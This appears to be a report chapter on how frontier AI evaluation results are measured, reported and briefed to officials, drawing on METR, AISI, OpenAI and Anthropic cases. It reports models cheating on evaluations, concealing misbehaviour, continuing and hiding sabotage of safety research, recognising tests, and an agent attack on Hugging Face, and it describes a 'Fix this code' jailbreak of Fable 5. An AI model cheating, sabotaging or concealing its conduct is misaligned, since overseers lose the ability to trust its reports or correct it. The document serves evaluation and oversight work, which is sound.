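According to the Frontier Model Forum, a common flaw in safety arguments is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A pass on a dangerous-capability test can be good evidence, but only against the abilities and success rates that the test could have detected. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should want evidence that cuts the odds of danger a hundredfold. If an unsafe model would cause harm in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in half as many, this takes 915 trials without harm. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes about 92,000, and the regulator should look for another kind of evidence.

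A success in the laboratory doesn't prove that harm is imminent. Someone still has to want to cause the harm, get access to the model, get past its safeguards and overcome the target's defences. Any of these may be easy for some attackers, but a capability test doesn't measure them. Defenders can use the model too, as Anthropic's partners did.

A few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a model's danger, for much the same reason as a short run of failed tests. Few capable attackers may have tried to misuse the model, and safeguards may have stopped those who did. After the launch of Mythos Preview, some sceptics argued that its danger was exaggerated because GPT-5.5, which had similar scores, hadn't caused a catastrophe after its release. AISI advised applying security updates, controlling access and keeping good logs, which was sensible because these steps are worthwhile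 even if the danger is smaller than the test suggests.

### When evaluators disagree

Much of the disagreement over Mythos Preview disappeared once somebody checked what each side had measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of the comparisons with GPT-5.5 used the older, weaker checkpoint. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. With newer and harder tests included, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Both estimates have wide margins of error, from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

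The two sides were also discussing different skills. The evidence for a jump in the ability to exploit flaws is strong. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free credits, so people were searching much harder. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools.

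When results conflict, the first step is to check whether the evaluators tested the same version of the model for the same ability, with similar tools and budgets. If one evaluator reports 60 failures and another reports a verified success with a better harness, the model has the ability, and the failures show that bringing it out may take skill. Averaging the two results would be a mistake. Averages make more sense for measuring how often a model does something, and then the most relevant test is the one closest to the intended use.

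Counting the evaluators on each side is a poor way to settle a dispute, because their results may not be independent. Two teams that use the same benchmark share its faults, and the Kimi K3 assessment is one set of tests, although two governments put their names to it. It also matters who benefits from a result. Anthropic benefits if customers think its model is powerful, so the curl maintainer's report is a useful check. But curl is a single, unusually well-tested program, which makes it a poor guide to software in general.

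If evaluators still disagree, they can exchange transcripts and run each other's tests on the same checkpoint. When a decision can't wait for that, officials should ask which of the conflicting results would be worse to ignore. A credible success at a dangerous task usually deserves a response even if other teams failed to reproduce it, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

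## What an evaluation report should contain

Readers can resolve a conflict between two results only if they know how each evaluator ran its test. Evaluators normally record this information, but much of it is lost before the public sees the result, because several people write up the same evaluation for different readers and most of them leave out details.

### From the private report to the system card

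The developer usually sees the fullest account. METR, for example, sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before publishing it in November 2025. A private report can include long extracts from the model's reasoning, the developer's confidential answers and working details of an attack, most of which the public report leaves out.

Some evaluators also publish a technical annex, which may be the only place to find a condition that limits the result. In AISI's technical report on whether models sabotage safety research, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) state that they could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models they tested but not of GPT-5, which anyone comparing the models needs to know.

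The developer's system card is the shortest account of an evaluation, often a few paragraphs per evaluator, and probably the one most people read. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, contains a one-paragraph summary of that report.

| Point | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating | Depends heavily on the treatment of cheating; no figures |
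| Amount of cheating | More than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness | "Unusually high" |
| Reason for the cheating | Prompts and task wording may affect the rate | May reflect better instruction following and more persistence |
| Concealment | Sol concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's incidents included attempts to get another copy to hide evidence | Not mentioned |
| Future models | A model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying | Not mentioned |
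| Basis for judging that Sol can't fully automate AI research | OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend | Other evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI |

OpenAI labelled the paragraph as its own summary, linked to the full report and kept METR's two main conclusions, that the measurement wasn't robust and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It also made clear that the explanation for the cheating was OpenAI's own. But the card omitted how far apart METR's estimates were and that METR had warned about later models.

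The last row of the table looks more like carelessness than an attempt to mislead. METR had relied partly on a trend that anyone can check. OpenAI replaced it with incident reports that only OpenAI could supply, which makes METR's judgement look less independent than it was. Developers could avoid such mistakes by printing the evaluator's summary in full and adding their comments underneath. METR's summary of the Sol evaluation would have fitted on about a page.

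A system card may also be a shortened version of the developer's internal documents. OpenAI describes its section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report. That report informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and contained details that could help attackers.

### STREAM and OpenAI's playbook

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each. For instance, a report earns half a point for giving a confidence interval, and a full point if it also gives the number of runs.

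STREAM requires all the information to be in one document. If a developer leaves out the human scores for a test, it gets no credit for them, even if the test's designers published them elsewhere. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook has no scoring system, but it covers agents as well as question-and-answer tests, and safeguards as well as capabilities. The two documents overlap a good deal, but each covers some things the other leaves out.

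*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their marks to the companies for comment before finalising them. The developers had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the marks show what they reported without it.

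### The items, one by one

OpenAI wants evaluators to begin by stating whether they are estimating the most a model can do, comparing models or testing a safeguard. STREAM also asks them to state what kind of attacker they have in mind, which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability being tested, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the evaluators register in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skill. Without a figure set in advance, a developer can see the result before deciding which scores would be worrying. None of the three reports stated specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

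STREAM asks for the number of questions in a test, their format, how the evaluators scored them and who wrote the answers. It also asks for a sample question, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Reed and colleagues point out that readers therefore couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something.

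The format of a test's questions can decide the result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone reading OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

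STREAM also calls for a human comparison, including the number of people who took the test and their qualifications. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison makes Gemini look better than it should. OpenAI's playbook doesn't call for a human comparison, which is a serious gap for readers who don't know whether 60% is a good score.

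Evaluators should give the exact model version, its safeguards, its tools and its reasoning setting, meaning how long it may think. Under STREAM, evaluators who tested an earlier version than the one released should also estimate the difference. GPT-5.5's results show why readers need these details. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives AISI's figure for the same model as 85.0% ± 11.6%. AISI may have changed the tasks, the budget or the version of the model, but OpenAI doesn't explain the change in its summary of AISI's work or say whether the "± 11.6%" is a 95% confidence interval or something narrower.

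The harness and the budget can change a score a lot, so both standards call for detailed descriptions of them. OpenAI asks for the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the time taken and the cost. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the evaluators should call it a lower bound. STREAM includes many of the same details and adds examples of the prompts and the data used for any fine-tuning. It is also better on statistics, because OpenAI's list of required details doesn't include confidence intervals.

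OpenAI's list is stronger on validity checks. It includes how evaluators looked for cheating, contamination, refusals, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and how confirmed cases affected the score. STREAM covers refusals and errors in the answer key, but none of its 28 criteria specifically addresses cheating or evaluation awareness. That omission was reasonable for written biology questions in 2025, but an agent with a computer has many more ways to cheat.

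Finally, a report should state the limits of its result. OpenAI's list includes how closely the test matches the broader claim. STREAM calls for a forecast of near-term performance, any notable disagreements about the results, and how much time there was to interpret the results before release. Neither list includes the access that evaluators requested and didn't get, though this often determines what they could have found.

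### What OpenAI left out

In a footnote, OpenAI says its playbook doesn't try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or propensity. This is a large omission, because Sol's cheating was the most striking part of METR's evaluation a month later, and much of the outside testing in the GPT-5.6 card concerns what the model tends to do.

AISI's sabotage results in that card give some idea of what a propensity report needs. In the first experiment, AISI gave Sol safety research to do and found no confirmed sabotage. In the second, AISI started Sol partway through an act of sabotage. Sol actively continued it in about 1% of runs, and hid this from the user in 76% of those cases. Sol showed signs of recognising the test in 3.2% of runs in the first experiment and 9% in the second. OpenAI also included AISI's caveat that AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models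 in the comparison.

That is a fairly good summary, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs. The 76% could mean 13 cases out of 17 or 76 out of 100. Readers would also need to know what instructions the model had, what it stood to gain from sabotage, and whether it behaved differently in the runs where it recognised that it was being tested.

OpenAI also has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but much of its playbook goes against that interest, since stronger elicitation and honest lower bounds make a model look more dangerous. Other parts suit the company better. The warning against excessive budgets in safeguard tests is fair, but a developer could also use it to dispute an unwelcome result. OpenAI also suggests its own Codex software as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, and asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex. When METR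 tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of under an hour, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes in its own harness, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical. An evaluator who ran only the baseline would have badly underestimated that model.

OpenAI's playbook is also almost entirely about what evaluators should disclose. It has no rules for how developers should summarise an evaluator's findings or mark what they have cut. Evaluators can still use the list, but they should add items on propensity, human comparisons, confidence intervals, access and redactions.

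### Redactions

Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold part of a report. The reader then needs to know whether the withheld part would change the conclusion, and an evaluator who has seen it can tell them without revealing what it contains.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, comes close to this. Anthropic had cut five passages from its public report and explained each cut in a footnote. METR applied the same four tests as in its 2025 review and found the cuts reasonable overall. However, it thought one of the stated reasons should have included operational security as well as public safety, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The missing material did not greatly affect METR's conclusions, and METR marked the places where it had some effect.

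Evaluators could also say whether the undisclosed material raised or lowered their estimate of the risk. If an evaluator rates a risk as low but says the public evidence alone would have led to a moderate rating, readers know that the reassurance depends on something they can't check.

Redactions are only part of what the public doesn't see, because a company can also leave information out of its report from the start. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR dropped or softened some criticisms as a result, labelling each change. In one answer, Anthropic said that a sabotage test had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on it than reported. METR published this and said it was now slightly less worried about the model's score but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. However, METR did not review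 whether Anthropic's report should have included the information in those private answers.

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR let companies redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and mentioned these edits only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers therefore don't know how many other edits there were. It would be better to mark every edit, even if most are trivial.

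When details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM proposes that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then provides a statement for the public report. An evaluator could do the same with its own confidential evidence by letting a second evaluator read it.

### Corrections

Evaluators revise published results for different reasons, and readers need to know which one applies. Sometimes the old figure was wrong. METR (2026) explained in March that it had corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons, and that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the earlier figures should no longer be used.

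In other cases the evaluator has changed the test. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Someone who compared GPT-5's old estimate with a newer model's new one would have seen an apparent gain that was partly due to the new test. METR avoided this by re-estimating the older models and showing both sets of results on one chart.

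A reviewer has a similar problem when a company revises the text under review. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, published both reviews with an appendix on the differences, and promised another if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinions. This makes it harder for a company to attach a favourable review to a text that the reviewer never saw.

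A good correction gives the date, the old and new figures, the reason for the change and its effect on the conclusion. Documents that repeated the old figure also need to be corrected. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has a change log, and the company dated the test results it added on 3 August. A developer could correct its summary of an outside evaluation in the same way, provided the evaluator tells it about the mistake.

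### Marking METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's public report on Sol is short, and METR was frank about its main weakness. Judged against a list that combines the two standards and adds an item on redactions, the report covers the claim and the limits well but the details of the test poorly.

| Item | What METR reported | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sol would not fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | What result would have changed METR's mind |
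| Tasks | The Time Horizon 1.1 software tasks | Which long tasks had no usable data once METR dropped the cheating runs |
| System | Access to the final model and a version without safeguards | Which of them produced the time horizon, and at what reasoning setting |
| Harness and budget | METR's ReAct agent harness | The token budget, the number of runs, and whether METR also tried Codex |
| Validity checks | A definition of cheating, two examples and three ways of scoring it | How often Sol cheated, how METR detected it and how much METR may have missed |
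| Limits | None of the three estimates is robust | What the OpenAI benchmark scores behind METR's conclusion were |
| Redactions | OpenAI reviewed the text, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone | Whether METR removed anything |

Some of the missing details are probably the same as in METR's other evaluations, where a specialist could look them up. STREAM would give the report no credit for those details, and an official with an hour to spare is unlikely to look for them.

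METR had reported far more about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. It gave that model 32 million tokens per attempt and found that the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14. The same monitor had detected 95% of known cheating by other models. METR also recalculated the time horizon without seven faulty tasks, which raised it from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 28 minutes. It listed OpenAI's assurances in a table and said it had not independently verified them.

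METR could reasonably give less detail about Sol's token budget than usual, because it had decided not to rely on the measurement. It had less reason to omit the cheating rate. According to OpenAI's card, AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR, however, detected a higher rate for Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated on the ReAct harness. These findings could both be right, since the tasks and detection methods differed, but without METR's figures a reader can't tell how much the two evaluators' results differ.

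## Briefing ministers, officials and executives

Few ministers will read a report like METR's on Sol, even with its gaps filled in. Most will get a one-page summary from an official or a ten-minute briefing from an adviser, and they may have seen a headline first.

### How findings reach the people who decide

In Britain, AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff can brief ministers directly, including on results that AISI doesn't publish. They also work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises hospitals, banks and other organisations on cyber defence. If AISI finds that a model can attack weakly defended networks, the NCSC can warn the people who run them before any minister makes a decision.

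In the US, the Commerce Department has made CAISI industry's main contact in government for testing. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of experts through which government evaluators give regular feedback. Classified testing can improve briefings as well as measurements. A weapons specialist may know whether a model's answer would really help someone and can explain why to an official with the right clearance, but nobody without clearance can check the explanation.

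CAISI's position has weakened since it described these arrangements in May 2026. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The instruction came days after a new executive order on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to handle AI's national security risks. CAISI still put its name to the Kimi K3 assessment in July, so the halt wasn't complete, at least for a Chinese model.

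By August the National Security Agency had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. In November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

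An informal channel to the White House probably makes briefing faster, but staff may find it harder to report something the White House doesn't want to hear. Without published results, outsiders can't compare what officials heard with what the tests found, and they can't examine the process either. The administration declined to give key documents about its testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

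Inside a company, results go to the people who approve releases. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. In 2024, OpenAI also gave a committee of its board the authority to delay a release. An outside evaluator's findings will often reach such a group through the developer's staff, who may have spent months preparing the launch. The evaluator could ask in advance for its one-page summary to go to the committee unedited.

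Officials' first briefing on an incident is sometimes about the company's own account. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed on the disclosure, according to a news report on the website of Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and a Republican colleague proposed a bill that would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models. METR's independent account did not come out until August.

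### Two Senate sessions in September 2026

Legislators usually have no access to confidential results, so they depend on hearings, private briefings and the press. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed the planned speakers as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody from an AI company was due to speak, whereas the witnesses at a House hearing in June included a Google vice-president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

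In a private briefing, a senator can admit to not understanding something, but nobody outside the room can correct a mistake. This programme put an investigator alongside someone who has campaigned for years for more caution, and the agenda included a pause in AI development. Senators would have needed to know when a speaker was reporting investigators' findings and when they were advocating a policy.

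METR's president, Chris Painter, testified in public two weeks later. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Painter gave the senators a few figures about the agents and told them that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. This was a good point to make, because most people would assume from the headlines that the agents had set out to attack a company. The number of agents seems to have changed, though. METR had described tens of thousands in its investigation, but in Liu's account of the testimony, OpenAI launched about 10,000. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but a hostile reader could use it to cast doubt on the rest.

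At the same hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." The answer is memorable and makes clear that the problem has already appeared, but it was based on one OpenAI model. Researchers studying that model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. A senator who remembered only Hobbhahn's answer might conclude that nobody can read any model's reasoning, although METR and AISI still learn a lot by reading it.

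The senators also had different decisions in mind. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted to know whether developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Andy Kim worried about how many incidents never become public. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst were concerned that slowing down would help China. The number of agents on a message board is useful evidence for Kim's concern but has almost no bearing on whether slowing down would help China.

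### What to put on the page

A briefing should therefore begin with the decision that has to be made. Officials may use the same cyber test to decide whether to ask a company to delay a release and whether to tell hospitals to update their software this week, but each decision depends on different parts of the test.

The finding comes next, in one sentence that keeps the most important condition. For METR's evaluation of Sol, that sentence might be "Sol cheated too often for METR to measure its ability reliably, but other evidence suggests that it can't fully automate AI research." Leaving out the first half would hide how weak the measurement was, and stating it alone would alarm people.

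The briefing should then say how likely the feared outcome is and how good the evidence is. After that, it should name anything the evaluators didn't test that could reverse the decision. For Mythos Preview's attack on a simulated network, the absence of defenders matters far more than the choice of harness. A full list of limitations belongs in the report, where a specialist can use it.

As in a full report, the evaluators should also state in advance what result would change their view.

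Finally, the official needs to know when the decision is due and when better evidence will arrive. If the two dates are a week apart, a temporary restriction may do little harm. If the evidence will take six months, the official has to decide without it, so there is no point in presenting the next study as a reason to wait.

### Likelihood and confidence

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

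US intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which gives each phrase a range:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Under the directive, analysts keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, while confidence depends on how good the evidence is. An evaluator might think it unlikely that a model can attack a power station but have low confidence in that judgement because the tests lasted only four days. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a reader who sees "moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely" may think that an attack is moderately likely.

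Readers need numerical ranges as well as probability phrases. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the UN climate panel, which uses a similar scale. People took the phrases to mean chances closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their interpretations closer to the panel's.

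Some officials leave uncertainty out because they fear it will make them look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments on 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Most of the loss of trust came from expressing the uncertainty in words.

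Those experiments were on the general public, but Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser studied national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But producing numbers themselves made people more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. An evaluator who writes "85%" should therefore record how often earlier estimates at that level were right.

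The directive's scale also stops at 1%, and some of the catastrophes that worry governments may be less likely than that. Words are a poor substitute for numbers when probabilities are that low. When Anthropic raised its rating of one risk from "very low" to "low", a minister couldn't have known from those phrases alone whether the risk had doubled or gone up tenfold.

### How METR worded a surprising result

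In 2025 METR found in a randomised trial that 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they had expected the tools to make them faster. The result surprised METR, which had recently published evidence that AI could do increasingly long software tasks, and it was easy to misread as proof that AI was useless.

METR considered titling its main chart with the finding that developers overestimated the speedup. That finding had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold for other developers and later tools, while the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero. But METR decided that the gentler title would understate a real effect it had measured. It kept "slows down" and, because it expected many people to see only the chart, fitted as much context as it could into the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience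 and the number of tasks.

METR describes two mistakes researchers can make when reporting results. They can emphasise what they believe is the right lesson, which misleads people if their own view of AI is wrong, or they can present only the data, which leaves a hurried reader to work out how far the result applies. METR tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper, because otherwise someone who knows less about the work would probably write the short versions.

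Many people thought METR's time horizons applied to every kind of task, but METR meant software tasks that a computer can score. METR's paper discussed these limits at length, but METR later wished it had made them clearer in places such as the blog post. An evaluator briefing a minister should check the shortest version of the findings most carefully, since it may be the only one the minister remembers.

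### Whether evaluators should recommend action

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 models and makes no policy recommendations. Between two models released six months apart, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, but AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. One minister could take these results as a reason to regulate and another as a sign that companies are improving.

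There are good reasons to stop there. Evaluators know about models but may know little about how much a delay would harm a hospital that wants to use one. Their recommendations can also make people doubt their measurements. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that opponents have already attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. METR says it generally puts accuracy ahead of influence, though it sees a place for advocacy by others.

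On the other hand, a minister may not be able to tell what follows from a result, and company lobbyists will offer their own suggestions. Hobbhahn's recommendations to the Senate included independent testing throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring and steps to keep models' reasoning readable. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) argued for acting before models learn to hide deception. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo, offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so it could benefit if lawmakers required more monitoring. Senators should know about this interest, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

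METR also makes recommendations, and The Decoder reports that it has called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents. This recommendation is about what evidence should exist. Evaluators are the experts on that subject, but they have much less authority on whether Congress should pause AI development. AISI seems to make a similar distinction, since it gave organisations practical security advice after testing Mythos Preview.

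*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about verdicts. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. A minister who receives only "low risk" can't challenge it. Any recommendation should come after the evidence, under its own heading, with a plain statement of what the evaluator values. Leaving recommendations out doesn't make a briefing neutral, because which trend comes first can influence a decision as much as an open recommendation.

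### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a test finding within a day or so. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

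Amazon's researchers then got past some of the safeguards by asking the model to fix code, which led it to point out the flaws. Fortune (2026) summarizes the technique as "Fix this code." In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The researchers had used publicly known flaws and ones they had planted, according to *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* in the Washington Examiner, which interviewed Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed their report at Anthropic's request. Amazon's chief executive discussed the finding with the White House by phone. The Decoder reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

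On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. That afternoon Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which barred access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

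Anthropic had argued that other available models could do the same thing. Fortune reports that officials weren't persuaded and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Sacks also denied a link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, Fortune reports.

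Both sides agree that the discovery of a jailbreak led to the order, but they disagree about what the jailbreak showed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight models the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* likewise says that "by all accounts" the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

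On the public evidence, Amazon had found a gap in the filters but little sign of a new danger. A fair one-sentence briefing would have been: "A simple request gets Fable 5 to find flaws that its filters should stop it from finding, but weaker public models find the same flaws." It isn't clear whether CAISI checked what weaker models could find before the order went out. Running the same requests on a few of them would probably have taken only hours. The order also didn't fit the finding very well, since the technique would have worked equally well for an American criminal. Officials may have had classified reasons for alarm.

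Test results had a clearer role in ending the controls, though the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic. The company worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment includes the old safeguards, it fits poorly with the original order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but only Anthropic has publicly reported CAISI's conclusion.

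Testing can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a group of more than 100 US companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That decision must have depended more on who would use the model than on how well its filters worked. The controls on both models ended on 30 June. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed this but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking."

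Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find out about it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first two. It might score high on the fourth, since newspapers described it within days. Officials would learn more from the four scores than from a single total, which could make a widely known but trivial bypass look as serious as a secret and dangerous one. But the companies would be grading faults in their own products, so a government institute should score the serious ones independently.

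### A specimen briefing

Here is a one-page briefing on an invented model, Alder 4, from an evaluator that informs without recommending.

> The decision is whether to ask the developer, by noon on Thursday 13 May, to limit Alder 4 to vetted users for six weeks. General release is due on Friday. With its safeguards off, Alder 4 took over a simulated company network in 4 of 20 attempts, at an average cost of $2,000 per success. The best public model succeeded in 0 of 20. Alder 4 is probably stronger, but 20 attempts each are too few to be sure. It is very likely (80–95%) that Alder 4 without safeguards could take over a small, poorly defended company's network once someone had given it a way in. It is unlikely (20–45%) that it could do this to a company with a competent security team. We have moderate confidence in the first judgement, because we checked every success for cheating but real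 networks are messier than ours, and low confidence in the second, because our network had no defenders. Skilled testers spent 90 hours on the release version and found no general way past its filters, but the average time needed to find one could still be as short as 30 hours. We didn't test defended networks, industrial equipment, or many copies of the model working together. Scores were still rising when the budget ran out, so these results are a lower bound. We will have results from a defended network on 21 May, and a single verified success there would raise our second estimate above 50%. If a public model matched Alder 4, limiting access would achieve less. The options are to release on Friday, limit access until the results of 21 May, or limit access for the full six weeks. Any limit would also delay the model's use by defenders who aren't on the vetted list.

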